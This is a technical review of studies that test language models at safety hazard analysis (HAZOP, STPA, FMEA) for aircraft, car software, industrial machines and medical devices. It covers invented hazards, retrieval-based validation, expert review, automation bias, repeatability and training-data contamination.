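Comparing generated hazards with past incidents is a weak test of whether experts had missed them. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) measures how closely generated scenarios resemble reports in ASRS, a voluntary reporting system for aviation. A close resemblance makes a scenario plausible, but it means that someone has already reported something similar. The paper acknowledges that a plausible event nobody has yet experienced would score badly. The reports also under-represent catastrophic accidents, because they favour events that people noticed and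 survived.

A hospital can instead record what goes wrong after the analysis. Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, for an FMEA by human experts at a hospital in Würzburg. The FMEA covered a new treatment that staff adapt to the patient's anatomy at each session. For the first year, the team documented every irregularity that quality checks detected, then used the records to re-examine its original analysis. Such records could also show which of the hazards a model adds occur in practice, although a year is too short to rule out rare failures.

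An experiment is quicker. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) took high-risk failures from the expert FMEA of the Radiation Planning Assistant and planted them in treatment plans. Eight physicists caught 27 of 40 errors in their normal reviews and 35 of 40 in a second round with a checklist. Researchers could test "QA step bypassed" in much the same way by giving two groups of users the same faulty plans, telling only one group that the program had already run checks, and counting how many users in each group skipped their own.

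## Which hazards did models invent, and does expert review catch them?

Nair's team discarded 44 of its 190 candidate failure modes as not meaningful or not relevant. Those labels can cover hazards that could never happen, hazards of some other machine, and statements too vague to use, each of which needs a different remedy. Hammad, Moro and Taher (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis*, found that supplying the right documents reduced the number of invented links between pieces of car software from 89 to none. Supplying documents does much less to prevent false reasoning and omissions. Expert reviewers have to find those, and there is little evidence on how many they catch.

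### Which errors count as inventions

An invented hazard either could not occur in the system as described or rests on a component, link or standard that doesn't exist. That covers the first four kinds of error here but not the last two:

| Error | Example | Invented hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent part or link | 89 links between software modules that the specifications don't contain | Yes |
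| Impossible causal chain | A wheel-brake fault that makes aircraft fly too close together | Yes |
| Real hazard of another system | A satellite communication error in an analysis of aircraft brakes | Yes |
| Made-up standard | No example in these studies | Yes |
| Vague item | "Window failure" for a car window that won't open | No |
| Duplicate | "Front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor" for one part | No |

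Vague items, duplicates and component faults listed as hazards waste a reviewer's time but contain nothing false. An example of such a fault is the satellite's "thermal control system malfunction" in *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), Thomas's slides on that trial. An overall share of valid items, such as the 19% to 37% Lee and colleagues reported for HAZOP scenarios, can't show which of these errors the other items contained.

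Both aircraft examples come from Raeisdanaei and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, in which the prompt included hazards of other systems. A tool could also mix up systems by carrying over details from an earlier session. Tetteh and colleagues' STPA tool listed this hazard when they had it analyse itself, and they present it only as a possible failure.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. For studies that rely on prompts, it lists the recurring problems as missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, unstated assumptions, weak remedies and trouble with the required format. Made-up standards are not on the list, so they may be rare, or researchers may seldom check for them.

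Some errors fall between these categories. In The Chemical Engineer, David Jamieson, whose company built HAZOP AI, describes two kinds of hallucination in the tool. It sometimes produced failure modes that weren't credible, which are invented hazards. It also drew conclusions that the available information couldn't support, some of which might be true. For example, a model might write that the water heater's thermometer sits beside the cold inlet. The description gives no basis for this claim, but the real heater might be built that way. A reviewer should ask the designer about the claim instead of deleting it.

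Other rows describe a real hazard but leave out what makes it dangerous. In *SAFARI* (2026), an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis of cars, models often identified the main malfunction but omitted a bend in the road, a slippery surface, poor visibility or surrounding traffic. They also frequently misjudged controllability, which is how well a driver could avoid the harm. Carmakers combine controllability with severity and exposure to get an integrity level from A to D, which determines how strict the development must be. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, misjudging controllability by one class can lower the level from D to C. Because these rows contain nothing invented, a reviewer looking only for inventions would miss the errors.

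### Eighty-nine links that the specifications don't contain

Hammad and colleagues worked with AUTOSAR, a standard architecture that divides a car's basic software into modules. One module, the watchdog manager, checks that other software is still running and reports failures to a diagnostics module. Faults can spread through dependencies like this one, so an FMEA needs a correct list of dependencies.

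They chose 15 modules with 95 documented dependencies and tested a small version of Qwen 3, a model from Alibaba, under three conditions:

| Condition | Found | Missed | Invented | Precision by matching | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 33 | 62 | 89 | 27% | 35% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 41 | 54 | 0 | 100% | 43% |
| Retrieval with filtering and validation | 95 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

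When the model had no documents, almost three quarters of the dependencies it listed were missing from the reference. Hammad and colleagues count all 89 of these missing dependencies as hallucinations, although that count would also include any real but undocumented dependencies.

According to the paper's abstract, filtering and validation eliminated invented dependencies, but ordinary retrieval had already done that. The full system instead improved recall. Ordinary retrieval gave the model the five passages closest in meaning to the request, and these often described a different module with a similar name. AUTOSAR has modules called Can, CanIf, CanSM and CanTp, whose specifications share much of their vocabulary.

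The researchers solved this by labelling every passage with the abbreviation of its module, so the filter limits a request about CanIf to passages with exactly that label. For an analysis of several modules, the filter also requires the specification to have a chapter on dependencies.

After the model has written its analysis, a validation program searches the passages for evidence that the modules interact. It accepts three kinds of evidence:

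- a function name that starts with the other module's abbreviation;
- a line that includes the other module's header file, which declares its functions;
- an explicit statement that one module calls the other.

If the program finds none of these, the user gets a warning instead of an analysis. For example, it rejects a request to analyse how the module that reads analogue signals depends on a bit-operations library, because neither specification mentions the other. In exploratory tests, validation blocked 12 of 47 analyses of several modules. Hammad and colleagues don't report whether any of those 12 involved modules that do interact. They also didn't test filtering without validation, so how much each contributed can't be determined from the results.

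### Why the perfect score says little about undocumented links

A high score was likely because Hammad and colleagues compiled the reference largely from the same specification sections that their system retrieves, so the model had to recover information already in its prompt. Two dependencies also needed special rules, which the researchers derived from AUTOSAR's start-up and scheduling requirements. The researchers deliberately chose 15 complex modules rather than a random sample, and they expect the system to do at least as well on simpler ones.

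The reference doesn't include undocumented dependencies, so missing them doesn't lower measured recall. If the 15 modules had another 30 dependencies that aren't in any specification, the system would have found 95 of 125, or 76%, but its measured recall would still be 100%.

Three safety engineers who reviewed the system's output noticed this kind of gap. They found the drafts useful, but the system had missed dependencies through shared memory and through interrupts, which make a processor pause one task to run another. One module can corrupt another's data in shared memory even if neither module's specification mentions the other. Engineers can look up documented dependencies themselves, so they probably need more help finding undocumented ones.

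Hammad and colleagues accept these omissions because they consider false positives more harmful than false negatives in safety-critical systems. An invented dependency can waste a design review and, as they point out, may mask a real hazard. Their priorities seem wrong for hazard analysis, because a missing row is harder to notice than an extra one.

### What a check against documents can catch

As with safeguards on a plant drawing, a program can detect invented parts if the documents are complete, but not false causal claims about real parts. In one FMEA row from Hammad and colleagues' system, a delayed write by the memory manager prevents the watchdog manager from saving its state before a reset, which could cause a false timeout on restart. A search for function names in the specifications can show that the two modules interact, but not whether a delayed write has this effect, which depends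 on the timing and design of the actual software.

References to standards have the same weakness. The system's model quoted a clause of ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, and Hammad and colleagues judged the quotation correct. But their validation program checks for links between modules and doesn't compare quotations with the standard.

Confirming that a source exists doesn't show that it contains the figures credited to it, and people misattribute figures too. In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) credits Qi and colleagues with figures of 64% for useful responses and 27% for incorrect content, which Diemert and Weber reported. Both papers exist, so checking for their existence would not have caught the error.

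Checking a worksheet against the system's documents catches only some omissions. A program could list every documented part and flag those without a row in the worksheet. But if no document specifies where the heater's thermometer sits, the program couldn't flag the possibility that cold water reaches it first. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* reports that a workflow with retrieval improved the quality of the hazards identified, but the list was still less complete than one made by experts working alone.

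HAZOP AI used only its own database and what users entered, and it checked the results of each step, but it still produced failure modes that weren't credible. The reason may again be that a document can confirm that a pump exists, but someone has to judge whether it could fail in a particular way.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose that every item a model generates should include its source, its assumptions and a record of the expert's decision. This would let a reviewer see at once which claims have no support. They also found that existing studies often include an expert without clearly defining the expert's role.

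### Experts who already had the answers

Iyenghar describes the experts' corrections in more detail. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4 Turbo, assessed four kinds of industrial machine under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. It had to list hazards, suggest safety functions (such as stopping a gate when it touches someone) and give the performance level each function required. The levels run from a to e, with e the most reliable. The required level depends on how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could escape.

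A panel of safety experts compared the answers with worked examples published by Germany's statutory accident insurers. ChatGPT then got a second prompt, which asked it to reassess the risks with certain protective measures in place:

| Machine | Reference | First answer | After the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorised gate: crushing, shearing | c, c | d, c | c, c |
| Autonomous transport vehicle: hitting a worker | d | d | c |
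| Weaving machine: crushing | d | d | d |
| Rotary printing press: three safety functions | d, d, c | d, d, c | d, c, c |

ChatGPT's first answers matched six of the seven reference levels. After the second prompt, it corrected its one mistake but made two new ones, so only five levels matched. The original mistake was too strict and would have cost the manufacturer money. The two new mistakes were too lenient, so a worker could have depended on a safety function that wasn't reliable enough. The experts corrected both. In their second prompt for the weaving machine, they also added a safety function ChatGPT hadn't named, safe torque off, which keeps the motor from restarting while someone's hands are in the machine.

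The wording of the second prompt probably caused the new mistakes. For the transport vehicle, the question was how measures such as obstacle detection affected the required performance level. But that level specifies how reliable the obstacle detection must be, so lowering it because the vehicle has obstacle detection is circular. ChatGPT lowered the level for three of the four machines. The gate's lower level matched the reference, but this one successful correction may have been luck.

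Iyenghar advises against extra prompts when the first estimates already match the reference. An engineer with a new machine can't apply this advice because they have no reference to compare the estimates with.

After expert review, the answers agreed completely with the reference, but the procedure was to repeat the prompts and corrections until they did. The agreement therefore doesn't show how many errors the experts would have caught without the reference. Clever Hans, the horse in the paper's title, seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people. ChatGPT also got plenty of cues, since the first prompts named the main hazard of each machine and the one for the printing press described all three safety functions.

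One value in the reference is doubtful, because Iyenghar uses level c for the printing press's third safety function but writes that the product standard specifies level d. ChatGPT covered 90% of the reference hazards for the transport vehicles, but Iyenghar doesn't identify the ones it missed.

The time savings are estimates. Iyenghar gives 30 minutes instead of an hour for the gate and about 35 minutes instead of 90 for the vehicles, without describing a timing method. It is unclear whether these figures include the experts' review. The paper illustrates its overall saving of 30–60% with a hypothetical project that takes 20 hours instead of 50.

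### Can a model's list narrow what an expert considers?

Reviewers can let inventions through when they aren't comparing the answers with a reference, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues' annotators did with the satellite error. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that a greater danger is what a plausible list keeps experts from thinking of. The paper describes four ways this could happen and gives each a factor, which is the share of an expert's ability to find further hazards that remains:

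| Mechanism | Effect on the expert | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The list's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention | Checking the list takes time away from independent search | 0.3 |
| Confidence | The expert drops some findings because the language model didn't list them | 0.7 |
| Time pressure | Managers shorten the schedule because the language model is fast | 0.6 |

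Siddique multiplies the factors, which leaves about 0.10 of the expert's ability. In the paper's example, an expert working alone finds 85% of the hazards and a language model finds 65%. An expert who reviews the language model's list then finds only 0.10 × 0.85, or 8.6%, of the hazards it missed:

- Share found together = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

The two together find 68%, compared with 85% for the expert alone. If the list had no effect on the expert, the same formula would give 95%.

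With these figures, reviewing the list beats working alone only if reviewers keep more than 0.20 ÷ (0.35 × 0.85), or about 67%, of their ability. Siddique states that the four factors are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The paper supports them with research on automation bias in other fields.

Some of its assumptions are too pessimistic. The attention factor implies that an expert with 30% of the time for independent search finds 30% as much, but people usually find the obvious hazards first, so the loss would probably be smaller. Other assumptions are too optimistic. The formula assumes that the expert keeps every real hazard on the list, and it leaves out the time spent on invented ones. Siddique also makes an arithmetic error, stating that the language model would have to find at least 74% of the hazards for review to match the expert alone, when the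 paper's formula gives 84%.

Siddique compares this way of working with three others:

| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| The language model goes first and one expert reviews its list | 68% |
| Three experts and the language model work separately, then merge their lists | 88% |
| An expert does the analysis and the language model handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| An expert goes first and the language model looks for gaps | 90% |

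Almost all of the 88% comes from the three experts. Siddique's formula still gives 87.8% when the language model's contribution is set to zero.

The 90% for going first leaves out time pressure, although Siddique writes that it also affects the expert's initial analysis. Applying the same factor of 0.6 lowers the result to 67%, slightly below the 68% for reviewing the language model's list. Without time pressure in either case, the figures are 90% and 70%. By this reasoning, going first helps only if managers give the expert enough time.

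Siddique recommends that an independent assessor ask how the team produced an FMEA table as well as what it contains. This makes sense without the formula, because two tables can look identical even if experts worked one out themselves and merely accepted the other from a language model.

### People working with and without a model

The opposite view is that a model's list can widen an expert's thinking, even when parts of it are wrong. Diemert and Weber, both experienced analysts, had the impression that ChatGPT's mistakes about the water heater sometimes made them think harder about the system. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue, but did not test, that a model could counteract confirmation bias, which leads engineers to overlook failures that don't fit what they already believe.

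In a randomised trial with 162 civil and construction engineering students, those who used ChatGPT recognised about 40% more hazards in construction designs than those who did not.

In a small security pilot, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), students decided which threats in a list were realistic. The two groups with advice from a language model correctly identified 8.1 and 9.4 threats on average, while the groups without it identified 6.0 and 7.4. But the groups with advice also accepted more false threats, possibly because the model had hallucinated. The students were given the list, so the pilot doesn't show whether advice makes people overlook threats that aren't on it.

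Other results support Siddique's position. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that language models had a negative effect when computer engineering students inspected requirements, the statements of what a system must do. The students looked for set types of flaw in fairly simple requirements, a narrower task than hazard analysis. Siddique also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities.

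None of these experiments measures the hazards that safety experts miss. No published trial appears to have compared experienced analysts carrying out the same HAZOP, STPA or FMEA with and without a model and counted the hazards each group missed. Results from students are a poor substitute because they could overstate both the benefit and the harm of using a model. Students may benefit from hints that experts don't need, and they have less knowledge to help them reject false ones.

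## Do the results hold for newer models, repeated runs and unfamiliar systems?

Most of the results so far come from models that their developers have since replaced. Diemert and Weber tested the ChatGPT of January 2023, while Lee and colleagues and Raeisdanaei and colleagues used GPT-4o, released in 2024. Current models are far better at software, mathematics and other technical work, so the old scores probably understate what models can do today. Nobody appears to have rerun the main comparisons with expert HAZOPs, STPAs or FMEAs on a 2026 model, so it is hard to tell by how much. The closest test, on car hazards, found that two of the old weaknesses persist.

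The publication date of a study is a poor guide to the age of its models. Collier and colleagues' 2025 paper on consumer products reports answers from November 2023, and a July 2026 paper by Tetteh and colleagues tests braking systems and infusion pumps with models from 2024 and 2025. The failures described in earlier sections stand as follows:

| Earlier failure | Later test | Result |
|---|---|---|
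| Leaving out the context that makes a hazard dangerous | *SAFARI*, on car hazards, with 2026 models | Persists |
| Ratings that differ from the experts' | *SAFARI* | Persists |
| Misreading a plant drawing | Questions to GPT-5 about one drawing, September 2025 | Better than GPT-4o-mini, but still with errors |
| Invalid HAZOP scenarios, bias towards procedures | None against an expert HAZOP | Unknown |
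| Component faults listed as system hazards | None | Unknown |
| Leaving out the missing brake command | None against the expert list | Unknown |
| Missing FMEA components | None on the same FMEAs | Unknown |

Engineers are already using language models for this work before these retests have been done. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), agents (language models that carry out long tasks using software tools) produced engineering documents for an ammonia plant, including a HAZOP with 16 nodes, 67 deviations and 72 scenarios. No HAZOP team has reviewed it. The HAZOP has only about one scenario per deviation, whereas "no flow" alone had three causes in the Ministry of Defence's refuelling example. The low ratio suggests that rows are missing, but only a comparison with a team's HAZOP could confirm that.

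### Nine 2026 models and a thousand car hazards

*SAFARI* contains 3,000 cases from the car industry's hazard workshops. In every case, a car produces drive force that nobody requested, but the road, weather, speeds and traffic vary. Two engineers checked each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. The cases use the industry's hazard analysis and risk assessment method, which isn't one of the three covered here but, like FMEA, requires a description of how harm comes about and ratings of the risk.

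The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1,000 of the cases, along with three solved examples for each. Another language model graded the written answers against the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4-mini's scores were:

| Part of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Causal chain of the hazardous event | 0.197 |
| Physical consequence | 0.626 |
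| People at risk | 0.971 |

No model scored above 0.200 for the causal chain, or about 1.8 on the grader's original scale of 1 to 5. The paper still describes the models as generally good at generating hazardous events. The high score for people at risk is weaker evidence of skill, because the scenario already identifies the other road user and whether the car has a driver.

Some of the low scores may be unfair. In the paper's example of missing context, the expert wrote that the car was going downhill, while the model put it on a straight road. The scenario printed with that example doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have lost marks for omitting a fact it wasn't given. But the model also left out the 33-metre gap to the car in front, which was in the scenario and affects whether the driver can react in time.

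The models did badly at deriving the integrity level. GPT-5.5 had the best result, a macro-F1 of 0.261. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each level, so rare levels count as much as common ones. The researchers also wrote a few fixed rules, such as giving any case with a pedestrian or cyclist the highest severity. These rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability alone, they scored higher than 13 of the 18.

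Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made them underrate hazards more often. Without this step, they put 14.9% of the cases that experts had placed at level A, B or C in the lowest class, which requires no special safety measures. That share rose to 41.0% when they wrote out their reasoning. Yet the best accuracy in the test, 53%, came from a Qwen model that had done so. Many of the cases belong in the lowest class, so a model can gain accuracy by choosing it too often. A company that picked its model by accuracy could therefore choose one that underrates serious hazards.

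### A slot for every command

Omissions can also be reduced without a better model. Tetteh and colleagues let the model write the losses, hazards and control structure freely. A program then creates a slot for each cell of the STPA grid, and the model has to fill each slot or mark it as not applicable.

As with Chen and Fleming's combinations, this guarantees full coverage only of what the model has listed. Suppose a model analyses the version of Diemert and Weber's water heater that has an inflow valve, but lists only the enable signal as a command. The program creates four slots for that command and the model fills them, so the analysis looks complete. But it omits the case where the valve stays shut while the element keeps heating the same water, because the program created no slots for the valve.

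Each slot also holds only one unsafe control action, although the *STPA Handbook* allows several in a cell. For example, sending the enable signal is unsafe when the water is already at its setpoint and may also be unsafe when the inflow valve is shut, but a model that gives the first answer has no room to add the second.

The researchers ran five models on automatic emergency braking, a drug infusion pump and the automatic landing system of a drone. The averages per system were:

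| Model | Reported unsafe control actions | Commands (a quarter of that) | Safety constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 11 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91 | 23 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 25 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 46 | 177 |

Since every command gets four slots, the fourfold difference between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 comes entirely from the number of commands in their control structures. Both models had a list of candidate commands to start from, which the tool's users supply with the system description. Either GPT-4o left out many commands, or Claude split single commands into several. It is unclear which from the counts alone, because no expert analysed the three systems for comparison.

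The reported counts also seem to include slots that the models marked as not applicable. The tool prompts for one safety constraint per real unsafe control action, but GPT-4o averaged only 35 constraints for its 45 slots. For DeepSeek-V3, eight of the empty slots came from answers that broke off partway. The tool recorded these as not applicable and logged the reason, but someone who reads only the finished table could wrongly conclude that the command is safe.

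More slots don't necessarily mean a better analysis. When the tool analysed itself, Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in the study, produced 156 slots and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 224. A keyword scan found 17 of 21 expected themes in Opus 4.8's analysis and 16 in Sonnet 4's. Tetteh and colleagues did not run Opus 4.8 on the brakes, the pump or the drone.

### Getting the same answer again

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different analyses. Tetteh and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. They ran every model except GPT-4o three times on each system, with a different seed (the starting number for the random choices) each time. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation of the count was at most 12% of the average. The exception was DeepSeek-V3 on the drone, where the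 count averaged 96 with a standard deviation of 23.

Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same number of unsafe control actions every time: 112 for the brakes, 120 for the pump and 72 for the drone. That number depends only on how many commands there are, so it would stay the same even if the model rewrote every unsafe control action. The keyword scan found slightly different themes in Gemini's three analyses of the pump.

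An analysis can also be perfectly repeatable but wrong. DeepSeek-V3's list of losses for the drone starts with death or serious injury to occupants, which a drone doesn't have. At zero temperature, a model picks the most likely next word each time, so it tends to repeat a likely mistake as consistently as a correct answer. A second model's agreement doesn't prove much either, because models learn from much the same text.

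Some variation is useful when the aim is to find hazards. Chen and Fleming's models found far more components when the researchers merged the answers to differently worded prompts, and four identical answers would have added nothing. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a study of data analysis with six models from three providers, recommends running the same task many times and using models from at least two providers. The study did not cover hazard analysis, but the fourfold spread in Tetteh and colleagues' results is a good reason to follow its advice for hazard analysis too.

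A result from a single run can also fail to replicate. In an early experiment, Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse itself, and it covered all the hazards specific to AI tools only when given the strongest set of instructions. They repeated the experiment at zero temperature and reported that the effect disappeared.

The matching rule can make two analyses look more different than they are. Tetteh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's analysis of the tool with GPT-4o-mini's, first by shared words and then by meaning, using embeddings:

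| Items | Matched by words | Matched by meaning | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 26% | 87% | 61 |
| Hazards | 20% | 71% | 51 |
| Unsafe control actions | 22% | 75% | 53 |
| Safety constraints | 16% | 58% | 43 |
| Controllers | 75% | 79% | 3 |

The matching rule hardly matters for controllers, probably because their names are too short to leave much room for paraphrase. For the other items, the true agreement probably lies between the two figures. The researchers treat matching by meaning as an upper bound, and their similarity threshold of 0.5 is low enough that some items with opposite meanings could easily have been counted as matches.

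Their match rate also divides the number of matches by the length of the longer list. Even if all 45 of GPT-4o's items matched items in Claude Sonnet 4's list of 183, the rate would be only 25%. A low rate can therefore mean that one list contains the other, not that the two models disagree.

### Recall or analysis?

A model may already have read the answers. If the reference analysis was public when the developers collected the training data, the model can score well by remembering it, a problem called contamination. Many of the systems in these studies carry that risk:

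| Test system | Study | What was public |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, electricity demand management | Qi and colleagues | The expert analyses used for comparison |
| Emergency braking, infusion pump, drone landing | Tetteh and colleagues | Braking is a classic STPA example, as they point out |
| Aircraft wheel brakes and other textbook systems | Raeisdanaei and colleagues | The *STPA Handbook*'s answers |
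| Four kinds of industrial machine | Iyenghar | Worked examples from accident insurers |
| Car software modules | Hammad and colleagues | The AUTOSAR specifications |
| Industrial equipment | Lynch and colleagues | Probably nothing, since the FMEAs were private |
| Unintended drive force in cars | *SAFARI* | Probably nothing until the researchers released the data |

Models do not always recall publicly available answers. Hammad and colleagues' small model missed most of the links between software modules when working from memory, even though the specifications are public. Llama 3 also needed private examples in the prompt to list most of the components in the private FMEAs.

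Contamination also limits how long a test stays useful. *SAFARI*'s 3,000 cases can now be downloaded with the experts' answers, so developers may include them in training data. If a 2027 model scored much higher on them, it might be better at hazard analysis, or it might have been trained on the cases.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan to avoid this problem by testing models on medical devices whose designs are private or new. Their August 2026 paper reviews earlier work and proposes the test, but has no results yet. They want to use at least two devices, including one that is software-based but has no AI, such as an infusion pump alarm. Experts would write the reference analyses and record where they disagree. The researchers would then compare a model with only a prompt, a model with retrieval, and a fuller system that links each item to its evidence, checks it and passes it to an expert.

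They would measure the share of the experts' items that each version finds, the share of claims that lack support, and the time experts spend on review. A longer list of hazards would not by itself count as success.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have related knowledge even when the design it analyzes is private. Overdoses and blocked lines are well-known hazards of any infusion pump, so a high overall score for this one could come mostly from those. A separate score for hazards that depend on private details, such as how a changed detection threshold delays the alarm when the drug flows slowly, would be more informative.

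Researchers could also alter a familiar design so that the published answer becomes wrong. In an ordinary emergency braking system, the controller sends a command to apply the brakes, and if the command is missing, the car hits the obstacle. In the altered version, springs apply the brakes unless the controller sends a signal that keeps them released. A missing signal stops the car abruptly in traffic, while a signal that lasts too long makes it hit the obstacle. A model that writes "signal not provided, so the car hits the obstacle" for the altered car is probably repeating descriptions of ordinary systems from its training data.

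Experts would analyse both versions and mark the cells whose answers differ. The researchers would run the model several times on each version, in separate sessions, and score only those cells. They would also need human teams for comparison, because the altered design might simply be harder. With invented scores for 20 such cells, the result might look like this:

| | Familiar design | Altered design | Errors that repeat the familiar answer |
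|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 18 correct | 9 correct | 8 of 11 |
| Human teams | 17 correct | 16 correct | 1 of 4 |

The human teams do almost as well on the altered design, so it isn't much harder than the original. The model loses half its score, and most of its errors would be correct for the original car, which suggests that it is recalling answers. If the human teams had also dropped to 9, the difficulty of the design would be the more likely explanation. None of the HAZOP, STPA and FMEA studies described here included such a pair of designs.
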